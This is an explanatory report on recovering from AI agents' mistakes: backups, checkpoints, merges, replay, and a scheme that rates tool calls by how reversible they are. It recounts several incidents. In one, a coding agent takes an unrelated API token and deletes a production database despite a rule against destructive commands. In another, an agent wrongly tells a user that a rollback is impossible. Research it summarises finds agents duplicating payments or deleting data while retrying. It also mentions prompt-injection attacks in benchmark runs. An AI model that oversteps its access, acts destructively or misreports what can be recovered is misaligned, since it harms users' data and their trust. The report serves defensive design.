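The log entry records who made the mistake and when, but not the old price of $40. The shop can't work out the old price from the new one, because setting the price to $45 gives the same result whatever it was before. A few actions can be reversed without the old value, such as "raise the price by $5", which the shop could undo by subtracting $5. But overwriting and deleting both discard the old value, so the shop can't restore it from a log that lists only those actions. A log of every value set since the first day would contain the $40, but only because it also stores prior values.

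In Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, the tool that changed records committed each change before it returned, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to undo. When the test program had saved the old values, it could write them back.

Many databases combine a snapshot with a log. Point-in-time recovery loads a snapshot and replays the logged changes up to a chosen moment. The hosting company Railway offers this for Postgres databases. According to its *Changelog #0306* (2026), the restored database goes into a separate service while the current one stays as it is. Someone who picks the wrong moment can therefore try again.

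Snapshots alone offer fewer points in time to restore to. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent damages a table and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup from before the damage has expired. The latest undamaged copy is a weekly one, which may be up to a week older than the damage. Railway therefore recommends using snapshots and point-in-time recovery together with logical dumps, which are exports of the database's contents that customers can store wherever they like and test easily.

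### Saving before acting

As with a file that a tool changes in place, the software has to save the old value before it acts. A safe order for the lamp would be:

1. Read the current price.
2. Write it to the record, and wait until the disk confirms that it has stored it.
3. Change the price.
4. Add the outcome to the record.

If the computer crashes after the second step, the shop has a note it didn't need. If the software changed the price first and crashed before writing the note, the $40 figure would be lost. Database designers use the term write-ahead logging for writing the note first. The software has to wait in the second step because an operating system may report a write as finished while the data is still only in memory.

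The saved values also have to cover exactly what the action changes. Suppose an agent saves the addresses of all customers in Leeds and then edits all customers in Leeds. If someone adds a Leeds customer between the two steps, the agent edits that record without having saved it. Doing both steps in a single transaction, with the records locked, prevents this. The system in *CoAgent* builds a way to undo changes into each tool from the start, because an undo often can't be worked out afterwards.

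Even a perfect record restores only the state it describes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* gives the example of an agent's tool definitions. Restoring the old definitions is simple, but it doesn't undo the calls the agent already made with the faulty ones.

### Checkpoints in coding agents

Several coding agents keep their own saved copies. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every user prompt. According to Anthropic, the user can open a "rewind" menu, pick an earlier prompt and restore the files, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

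Because each checkpoint corresponds to a prompt, a rewind can't undo only some of the edits a prompt led to. If one prompt led to thirty edits and only the last was bad, rewinding past that prompt removes the other twenty-nine too. Restoring only the conversation or only the files can also confuse the agent. For example, if the user rewinds the conversation but keeps the files, the agent continues with no record of edits that are still there.

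The largest gap is that checkpoints record only the changes an agent makes through its file-editing tools, and miss those made by shell commands, which the agent runs in a terminal. Claude Code's rewind would therefore not have recovered the home folder that Claude Code deleted with `rm -rf` in December 2025. Anthropic's kit for building agents and a rival product, CodeBuddy Code, have the same limit. Anthropic lists only three tools whose changes its kit tracks. WorkBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* gives `rm` and `mv` as examples of commands whose effects its checkpoints miss.

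Claude Code's checkpoints leave out other changes as well:

- Most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job.
- Most changes that a person or another session makes to the same project.
- Files that are symbolic or hard links, which a rewind skips with a warning.

Anthropic tells users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history. This is sound advice, although Git can also fail to restore everything, as it did in the Cordon trial. Checkpoints suit the common case in which a programmer wants to undo the last few edits. They protect poorly against a destructive command, which bypasses them and may also delete the folder that holds them.

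### Failure domains

Keeping more copies helps only if they aren't all in the same failure domain, which is the set of things that a single fault, credential or command can destroy together.

Suppose someone keeps n copies of a file for a year. Each fails independently with probability p, and a common cause destroys all of them with probability c. The file is gone if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't but every copy fails separately:

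P(total loss) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With p = 0.01, n = 3 and c = 0.001, the chance that all three copies fail independently is one in a million. The total chance of losing all three is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.001000999, and the common cause accounts for 99.9% of it.

| Copies | Chance of total loss, no common cause | Chance of total loss, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.099% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.110% |
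| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

A third copy cuts the risk a hundredfold in the middle column but by only about 9% in the last. Moving a copy elsewhere reduces the risk far more. If separate accounts and locations reduced c to one in 100,000, two copies would be about nine times safer than three copies with the original c.

These numbers are illustrative. In practice, the hard part is finding the common causes. Copies in different cities can still depend on one account. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the data of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with 615,000 users, and keeping copies in more than one of Google's regions didn't help. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), a backup with another company saved the data. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway's infrastructure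 offline. Blocking an account doesn't necessarily destroy the copies that depend on it, but the owner can't reach them.

An agent adds a common cause that backup plans seldom allow for, which is a valid credential used by mistake.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database on Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened the next day:

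1. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a service's data.
2. It looked for an API token, a string that programs use like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
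3. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway asked for no confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database and, as Crane understood it, all of its volume backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the result is consistent with such a wrong guess.

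The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treated the three months of data as permanently gone. That matches Crane's first post, which he wrote when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He later posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces that post, dated 27 April. According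 to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they got in touch with each other. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for roughly two days.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked this, but Crane would have had good reason to object if it was false. The later reports are therefore more credible than the early ones, and the loss was probably temporary.

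The data survived because Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or fire, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups' entries and made them look unavailable on screen. It is therefore unclear whether the agent destroyed PocketOS's ordinary backups or only hid them, but the customer couldn't use them either way. The agent's token gave no access to the copies that Railway could restore.

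The two sides also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that they couldn't be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, including single-project tokens, but conceded that the creation process didn't make clear which to choose. Under either account, a token limited to the staging environment would have blocked the deletion.

### What Railway changed

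Before the accident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deleted the volume immediately when a program sent `volumeDelete`. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to programs, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

Another customer had already run into the old behaviour. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had sent the same request for the wrong volume and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, which suggests that customers couldn't count on them, even if they existed.

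The new window doesn't cover damage inside a volume that still exists. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted part of a database with a command asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A reply explained that Railway's safeguards apply when someone deletes the volume itself. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another customer, denseflux, reported that an agent had mistakenly connected a new program to the production database and overwritten it. Railway's automated reply offered no restoration and suggested turning on backups, which the customer's cheaper plan didn't include.

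Railway's backup documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a reply on the company's behalf promises to separate backups from volumes. The same thread includes a warning about storing backups in a Railway "bucket", a container for files. The bucket belongs to the project, so deleting the project also deletes the backups once the 48 hours are over.

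### Backups that fail or seem to be missing

The Replit accident of July 2025 also involved data that only seemed to be gone. The agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which was wrong. Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident* reprints a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project. He also admitted that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may be why it was wrong. Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

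In both accidents, the customer got false information about recovery, from an agent in one and a backup screen in the other. A company should therefore keep written recovery instructions where its agents can't change them, and ask its provider about hidden copies before rebuilding.

The opposite mistake is to rely on a backup that doesn't work. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production company's server. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent had acted on its own and said that the main problem was a failed backup. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон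 шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 later announced its investigation had found human error at the production company, Mastiff, "not AI". TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

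Regardless of who deleted the edit, the raw footage survived, so the team could edit the season again. Keeping the originals preserved footage that could not be filmed again, but not the months of decisions about how to use it. Editing programs usually store those decisions in a project file that is tiny compared with the footage, so storing a copy elsewhere costs almost nothing.

The failed backup also shows that p can be much higher than 0.01. A backup that has silently stopped working has a p of 1 and adds no protection. The only good test of a backup is to restore from it regularly into a separate place and check the result.

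### Stopping an agent from rewriting history

A history protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't change it. Instructions alone don't ensure this. In its explanation to Crane, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, but it had deleted the volume anyway.

Separate credentials are the simplest protection. The agent's account can change the live data, while a different account makes the backups, and its password isn't stored anywhere the agent can read. It is safest for the backup system to log in to the live system and collect the data. If the live machine sends the backups instead, it has to hold a credential for the backup store, and an agent on that machine may find that credential, as Cursor's agent found the token.

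Write-once storage goes further by letting a program add a file that nobody can alter or delete until a set date. Amazon's S3 storage service offers this in two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file, while in compliance mode nobody can, including the account's owner. Closing the whole Amazon account deletes locked files even in compliance mode, so a second copy under another account is worth having.

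Version control needs a similar rule on the server. Normally, a programmer who sends work to a shared Git repository adds new versions on top of the old ones. A forced push replaces the shared history with the sender's and can drop other people's work. Administrators can set the server to reject forced pushes and branch deletions, including those an agent attempts.

Git also makes tampering easier to detect. Each saved version includes a checksum that depends on the version before it, so changing an old version changes every checksum after it. Someone who has kept the latest checksum elsewhere can tell that the history has changed, but can't use the checksum to recover the lost version.

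Even a locked store has weak points. If it keeps only the last 50 versions of a file, an agent stuck in a loop can save the file 50 times in a minute and push out every good version without deleting anything. Keeping versions for a fixed time avoids this but uses more disk space. Encryption is another weak point, because an agent that deletes the only key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once.

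### Storage and secrets

A backup history takes less space when each backup after the first stores only what changed. If a 20 GB database changes by 2% a day, thirty full daily copies would take 600 GB, while one full copy and 29 sets of changes would take about 32 GB. Railway stores backups this way and charges only for data that isn't already in the volume or another backup. But if an agent rewrites every row, even with trivial changes, the next backup will be almost as large as the database.

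A history also keeps things people wanted to remove, which is a more serious problem. If an agent saves a password in a Git repository and deletes it in the next version, anyone who can read the history can still find it. Agents' logs cause the same problem because they often include the full contents of files the agent has read. The practical remedy is to change the password at once, which makes the old copies useless. To reduce the problem in future, the company can set its logging program to store a label in place of each known secret, and can let fewer people read the history than the current files.

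### Erasure requests

Personal data is harder because nobody can change a person's medical history the way they change a password. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have their data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it or the person withdraws the consent that its use depended on. Exceptions include records the law requires the company to keep and data it needs for legal claims. A company that puts all its customer records in write-once storage for seven years may therefore be unable to erase data when the law requires it.

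Regulators don't generally expect companies to remove one person's data from every backup. The UK's regulator, which applies a nearly identical article, lets a company leave data in backups for a time after erasing it from live systems. The company has to put that data "beyond use", which means keeping it only until it is overwritten on the normal schedule and not using it for any other purpose. It also has to tell the person clearly what will happen to the backups. Denmark's regulator expects companies to erase the data from backups where this is technically possible. Where it isn't, the company has to erase the data again if it ever restores the backup.

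Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase her data on 3 March, and the last monthly backup is from 1 March. The shop deletes her from the live database and adds her customer number to a short erasure list, which it stores apart from the backups. On Railway's schedule, the 1 March backup expires on 29 May. If the shop has to restore it in April, it deletes everyone on the erasure list again before anyone uses the database. Without the list, the restore would bring back her data and she would start getting letters again.

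This method needs backups that expire, so it doesn't work for a log that the company means to keep forever. It is best to leave personal data out of such a log from the start. The log can record that an agent changed the address of customer 4172, while the company keeps the old and new addresses in an ordinary table, where it can delete them. The customer number still counts as personal data as long as someone can link it to the customer, so the company also has to delete that link.

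Some companies instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when an erasure request arrives. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in locked storage. The legal position is less settled. Blockchains are shared logs that nobody can edit, and France's regulator has described similar techniques for them as coming close to erasure rather than equal to it. European regulators also still treat encrypted personal data as personal data. The method fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key, most likely in an old backup.

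## Restoring a past state after others have made changes

A saved copy holds only work done before the save. Suppose the office manager's agent edits the shared index at ten, and a colleague adds an entry at eleven. At noon the manager spots a mistake in the agent's edit and restores the copy from before ten. This removes the mistake, but also her colleague's entry. The colleague is a later writer, meaning a person or program that changes the data between the agent's action and the undo.

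### Three ways to restore a file

Say the agent wrongly changed the contracts' listed location from cabinet 3 to cabinet 7, and the colleague then added that personnel files are in cabinet 9. An unconditional restore replaces the whole file with the saved copy, so the colleague's entry disappears.

A more careful program restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. It compares the file's checksum with that of the version the agent left. Here they differ, so the program leaves the file as it is. The colleague's entry is safe, but the index still lists the wrong cabinet for the contracts.

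A three-way merge, which Git uses to combine two people's work, can fix the mistake and keep the entry. The common starting point is the version the agent left, and the program treats the saved original and the current file as two sets of changes to it.

| Entry | Agent's version | Saved original | Current file | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Cabinet 7 | Cabinet 3 | Cabinet 7 | Cabinet 3 |
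| Invoices | Cabinet 5 | Cabinet 5 | Cabinet 5 | Cabinet 5 |
| Personnel files | No entry | No entry | Cabinet 9 | Cabinet 9 |

If only one of the original and current versions differs from the agent's version, the merge uses that one. If both differ in the same way, it uses the change they share. If they differ in different ways, for example because the colleague has since changed the contracts to cabinet 8, the program stops and a person has to choose. The merge therefore needs a copy of what the agent wrote as well as the original.

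The merged index can still be wrong. If the colleague had written "the spare key is in cabinet 7, with the contracts", the merge would change the contracts' listed location back to cabinet 3 but leave her sentence unchanged, so the index would contradict itself. Whichever method the manager uses, she should save the current file first so that she can recover anything the undo removes by mistake.

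### Recovery experiments

Waghmare and Sufi tried all three procedures on four short test documents in four situations, which gave 48 observations. In 12 of these, the test program couldn't save the original and so withheld the agent's edit. The table shows the other 36. All four documents gave the same result in every case.

| Later change | Unconditional restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
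|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| In another paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| On the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

These results follow almost directly from how the procedures work. The experiments with Git and SQLite are more informative because they tested undo commands that people actually use. They ran six tools in 16 situations, each with two sets of test data, and a full repeat of the 32 observations gave the same results.

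In Git, a soft reset can undo the latest commit by moving the branch back one version, without changing the files on disk. This undid the agent's commit when it was still the latest. After a contributor added another commit, the same command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file remained on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the reset from removing the wrong commit.

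The soft reset also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge that someone else had begun. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps marker files that record which other version it is combining. The reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not these markers. The next commit would therefore be an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch, and Git might later try to merge the same changes again.

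In SQLite, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that checked only for that would have counted the undo as a success. The same test would have reported a failure in the harmless case where SQLite kept an empty table for its row counters. A good recovery test has to check both that the agent's change is gone and that later work remains.

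Undoing a change to a single row worked better because the test program restored the saved value only if the row still held the agent's value. Edits to other rows didn't prevent the undo, and if someone had since edited the same row, the program changed nothing.

In some of the browser trials, the person who wrote the draft also made the later changes. One test page saved the first edit but not the second. When the researchers opened the page's address afresh, all three browsers returned the first edit. Reopening the closed tab recovered the final text in Chromium and Firefox, but only the first edit in Safari. Users are more likely to miss an outdated draft than an empty box. After a full restart of Chromium or Firefox, only the text that the page had saved in the browser's local storage returned.

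All of these tests used small, invented examples chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often an undo destroys someone's work. Every later change was also complete before the undo began, whereas in a real office a colleague might save the file after the program checks it and before the program replaces it. The row update avoids that gap because it checks and writes in a single database command.

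### Rewind, repair and replay

A merge combines the results of people's work. Another approach is to go back to the old state and repeat the work itself. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email store that does this for the people who run mail servers. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly on Monday, and it discards good messages until she notices on Wednesday. She recovers in three steps:

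1. She rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. She repairs the fault, here by correcting the filter.
3. The undo program replays everything that senders and users did from Monday to Wednesday. The lost messages now pass the filter, and users' own changes to their mailboxes happen again.

For the replay, a program between users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it. It records what the user wanted to do, such as delete a particular message, because a faulty server may have done something else.

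Replay can change or remove messages that people have already read. For example, the corrected filter might block a message that someone read on Tuesday. The store keeps a checksum of what each user saw and compares it with the replayed version. If a message has changed or vanished, the store adds a note to the mailbox with an apology and an explanation. It ignores extra messages and changes of order, which are unlikely to trouble users.

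People may also have acted on what they read. If a user deleted a message because of its contents, and the contents change in the replay, the user may no longer want it deleted. The store cancels such deletions and notifies the user, who can then decide again whether to delete the message. This creates some extra work but doesn't destroy anything.

The store treats rejected mail differently. When it can't deliver a message, it immediately sends the sender a notice that it will keep trying, then typically waits four hours before sending the final rejection. If the operator fixes the fault in that time, the replay delivers the message. Once the final rejection has gone out, the replay leaves the message undelivered, since the sender may already have made other arrangements.

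In a simulation with 10,000 users, the undo program added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical mail session. Brown and Patterson estimated that a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of recorded requests, once they had fixed a bug that more than doubled the size of the log. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as requests arrive at peak times, so an hour of peak traffic would take about 46 minutes to replay. In the meantime, incoming mail has to wait, and users can read their mailboxes but not change them.

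The method suits email because nearly everything users do passes through a few standard kinds of request, and Brown and Patterson needed only 13. It is harder to apply to a shared folder, since any program can change a file and few programs record what the user was trying to do.

### When the agent's memory goes back but the world doesn't

The email store keeps its record of requests outside the part it rewinds, so rewinding doesn't erase that record. Many agents lack such a record, so an agent restored to a point before a payment may pay again. If the agent gives the second payment a new reference number, the bank won't recognise it as a repeat.

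*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated bank to test whether an agent restored to an earlier point would repeat a payment. The agent repeated it in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The test used one model and placed the restore point just before the payment, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. A restored agent may also hold a one-time approval that it has already used. A service can refuse such an approval if it keeps its own list of used approvals.

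Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible effect in a log that the restore doesn't roll back. When a restored agent makes a call, a program compares it with the log. If the agent is repeating an earlier payment, the program returns the saved reply without paying again. If the amount or recipient is different, it blocks the call until someone confirms that the agent is meant to do something different. A small language model makes the comparison because the wording and reference numbers may change between attempts. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this part, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab also gives a restored agent saved replies so that it doesn't repeat finished actions.

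A log may still not show whether a payment went through if the connection failed before the bank replied. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the outcome as unknown until the service can supply evidence, and notes that none of the recovery systems it compares removes the need to do this. The software should therefore check with the bank before it lets the agent try the payment again.

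The opposite mismatch arises when the files are restored but the agent keeps its memory. The agent may usefully remember that a certain repair failed, but it may also wrongly believe that a file still contains a correction that the rollback removed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore treats choosing what the agent should remember as part of the recovery.

### Agents that change their own tools and prompts

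Some agents modify their own instructions, tools and settings, and a change that helps at first may later need to be undone. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. An undo that always sets the limit to 30 would restore the wrong setting on another system where the limit had been 20, or where there had been none.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such changes for 600 simulated tasks, along with a way to undo each one. They then tested each undo from many starting states. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41%) had an undo that failed.

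Giving the model feedback and letting it try again repaired none of the 197 failures. The main obstacle was that the model's undo commands could not do things like put an item back in its exact place in an ordered list. Even a program with access to the hidden test details could build a working undo for only 48 of the failures using those commands. With a richer set of commands, the program repaired 191 and the model repaired 180. For the 48 failures that the original commands could fix, the model needed more specific feedback. It repaired none of them when told roughly what kind of fault there was, and 38 when told exactly which settings were still wrong.

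The researchers also tested what happens when someone makes a legitimate change before the undo. They used 300 new tasks and counted an undo as successful only if it removed the earlier change and kept the legitimate one.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restoring only the affected parts | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
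| EvoUndo's written undo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full snapshot was bound to fail because it erases every later change. The simpler method of saving and restoring only the affected parts did best, and EvoUndo never succeeded where it failed. Even so, that method failed almost half the time when someone later changed the same part. A written undo may still be useful when software can't save the old state and put it back directly, but the experiment doesn't test this or include outside services.

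Testing undos from more starting states makes the ones that pass safer but rules out some good ones. With two test states, 16.8% of the undos that passed were unreliable in further tests. With 20 states, none were, but the share of faulty undos that the model repaired fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that restoring an old prompt may not be enough. If the agent has since changed how it stores memory, the old version may be unable to read it. The paper recommends keeping the old settings with the matching tool versions and memory format, and rehearsing the whole recovery.

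### Who should carry out the recovery

The agent that made the mistake can respond at once and has the details of the task. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that relying on human operators for every repair isn't practical, and uses people's preferences to guide the agent's repairs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. The difference suggests that self-recovery helps, though easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to fix.

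But a repair can add to the damage. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent did something harmful when it tried again, and the harm remained when the run ended. After adjusting for how they chose the cases, they estimate a rate of 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an earlier effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the cases came from one small model or from older ones such as GPT-4o, and nearly all involved a simulated shop, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

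*UndoBench* (2026), from the same team as EvoUndo, found a similar weakness when a service carried out a request but its confirmation was lost. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do when the confirmation was lost. Retrying duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models also did worse at recovery than at the tasks themselves. An agent's skill at a task is therefore poor evidence that it can recover from failures. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that even with explicit recovery strategies, the most capable models it tested didn't recover completely.

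A separate program can use its own credentials and follow rules that people have tested in advance. It also doesn't share the agent's mistaken picture of events, which was Vanlightly's concern about the Gemini agent. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) proposes a controller that decides whether the task may continue or has to stop. If a saved document is sound but it's unclear whether an outside request went through, the controller can forbid a retry.

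Such a program can only apply the rules it has. Trofimov and Novikov checked how well a program would do if it flagged calls that repeat an earlier one. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. But in 30 of the cases they studied, it would also have flagged calls that the task needed. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping basket may have to add the same product again.

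A person can investigate cases that the rules don't cover. If the agent and a colleague have both changed the contracts entry, the office manager can ask the colleague or look in the cabinet, and she can phone a supplier about a payment. But people are slower and also make mistakes. Brown and Patterson cite estimates that operators' errors cause 20% to 50% of system outages. In an earlier paper, *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, they point out that automation leaves people with the hardest problems and little practice at solving them. Their email store therefore takes a snapshot before each rewind so that the operator can undo the rewind.

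For the shared index, a separate program could restore the old text if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. If someone has, the program could prepare a merge in a staging area and show it to the manager beside the current file. The agent could suggest how to resolve conflicts but shouldn't have permission to apply its suggestions.

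## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Undoing an action often depends on a copy saved beforehand, so software has to decide how to handle each tool call before it runs. The office manager's agent can list the shared folder straight away. The software should copy any file the agent is about to delete or overwrite, hold the summary email, and ask a person before the agent removes access it can't restore.

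Checking an action only after it has run is risky because a mistake may not be visible. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls an action that appears to succeed but does something other than what the agent intended a "silent failure". The agent gets no error message, so its later steps build on the mistake, as happened when Gemini CLI tried to move files but renamed and overwrote them instead.

The calls most worth checking are the ones that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed recorded runs of agents on customer service and programming tasks. Each additional wrong step that changed something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Wrong steps that changed nothing had little or no effect. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success (odds of four to one) to about 24%.

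### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples come from their own list of rated tools.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify someone |
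| R2, compensable | Reaching an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Changing database rows without saving the old values | Never act alone |

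An action is R1 only if it meets the three requirements for exact restoration. The agent can take an R4 action only if a person authorizes it. The program that Waghmare and Sufi tested is simpler than this policy. It requests approval before any R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent's existing permissions.

A tool's class can depend on its arguments, the details the agent fills in for each call. For example, a file-editing tool with a preview option changes the file unless the agent asks for a preview. Each tool therefore starts in the class of its broadest effect, and rules lower the class for narrow, recognizable kinds of call. These rules have to describe what is safe, because a search for dangerous words misses too much. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that deletes rows.

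A tool that nobody has rated gets R4, unless its maker is trusted and has described its effects. If that rating is too cautious, it leads to an unnecessary question rather than lost data. An organization can lower a rating if it records a reason, such as a confirmed copy of the file, but it can't lower the rating of a call that discloses information.

Waghmare and Sufi classify an email to outsiders as R4, but *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. That may be fair if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but a correction can't make a leaked salary list private again.

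### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Sufi then reviewed 150 of these draft ratings and gave his own rating for 148 of them.

| Class in the registry | Tools | Tools Sufi rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
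| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |

Most of the tools change nothing, but 115 of the 203 that make changes are R4. These counts don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions, since an agent may call one read-only tool a hundred times and send a single email.

Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 of the 148 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. Just over three quarters of the matches were at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4. He moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools into classes that require approval, so the two sets of ratings would produce very different systems. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

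The protocol lets a tool's maker add hints that mark the tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could find comparable hints. The resulting classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, with 85 rated higher and 33 lower. Some difference was inevitable, because no combination of hints produces R2. More worryingly, ten tools rated R4 in the registry were marked read-only. A system that relied on the hints would run 20 tools that would need approval under the registry's classes, and would stop 41 that would not. The protocol includes a warning against trusting hints from an unknown source.

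None of these figures measures accuracy, because the hints and the registry are both sets of judgements, and either could be wrong about a given tool. Sufi's review wasn't independent, since he is a coauthor and approved 139 of his ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. At least one suggestion was wrong, an R0 rating for a browser search tool, because the AI system had missed an option that saves the results to a file. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules. Measuring accuracy would require performing the actions and trying to undo them, as the recovery experiments did for a handful of tools.

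### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested their classes on 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In 949 of these, the data contained planted instructions meant to trick the agent into a harmful action, an attack known as prompt injection. The other 1,209 were benign. The researchers counted how often each of several rules would have stopped the agent to ask for approval.

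The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could link it to a particular action.

| Rule for asking | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

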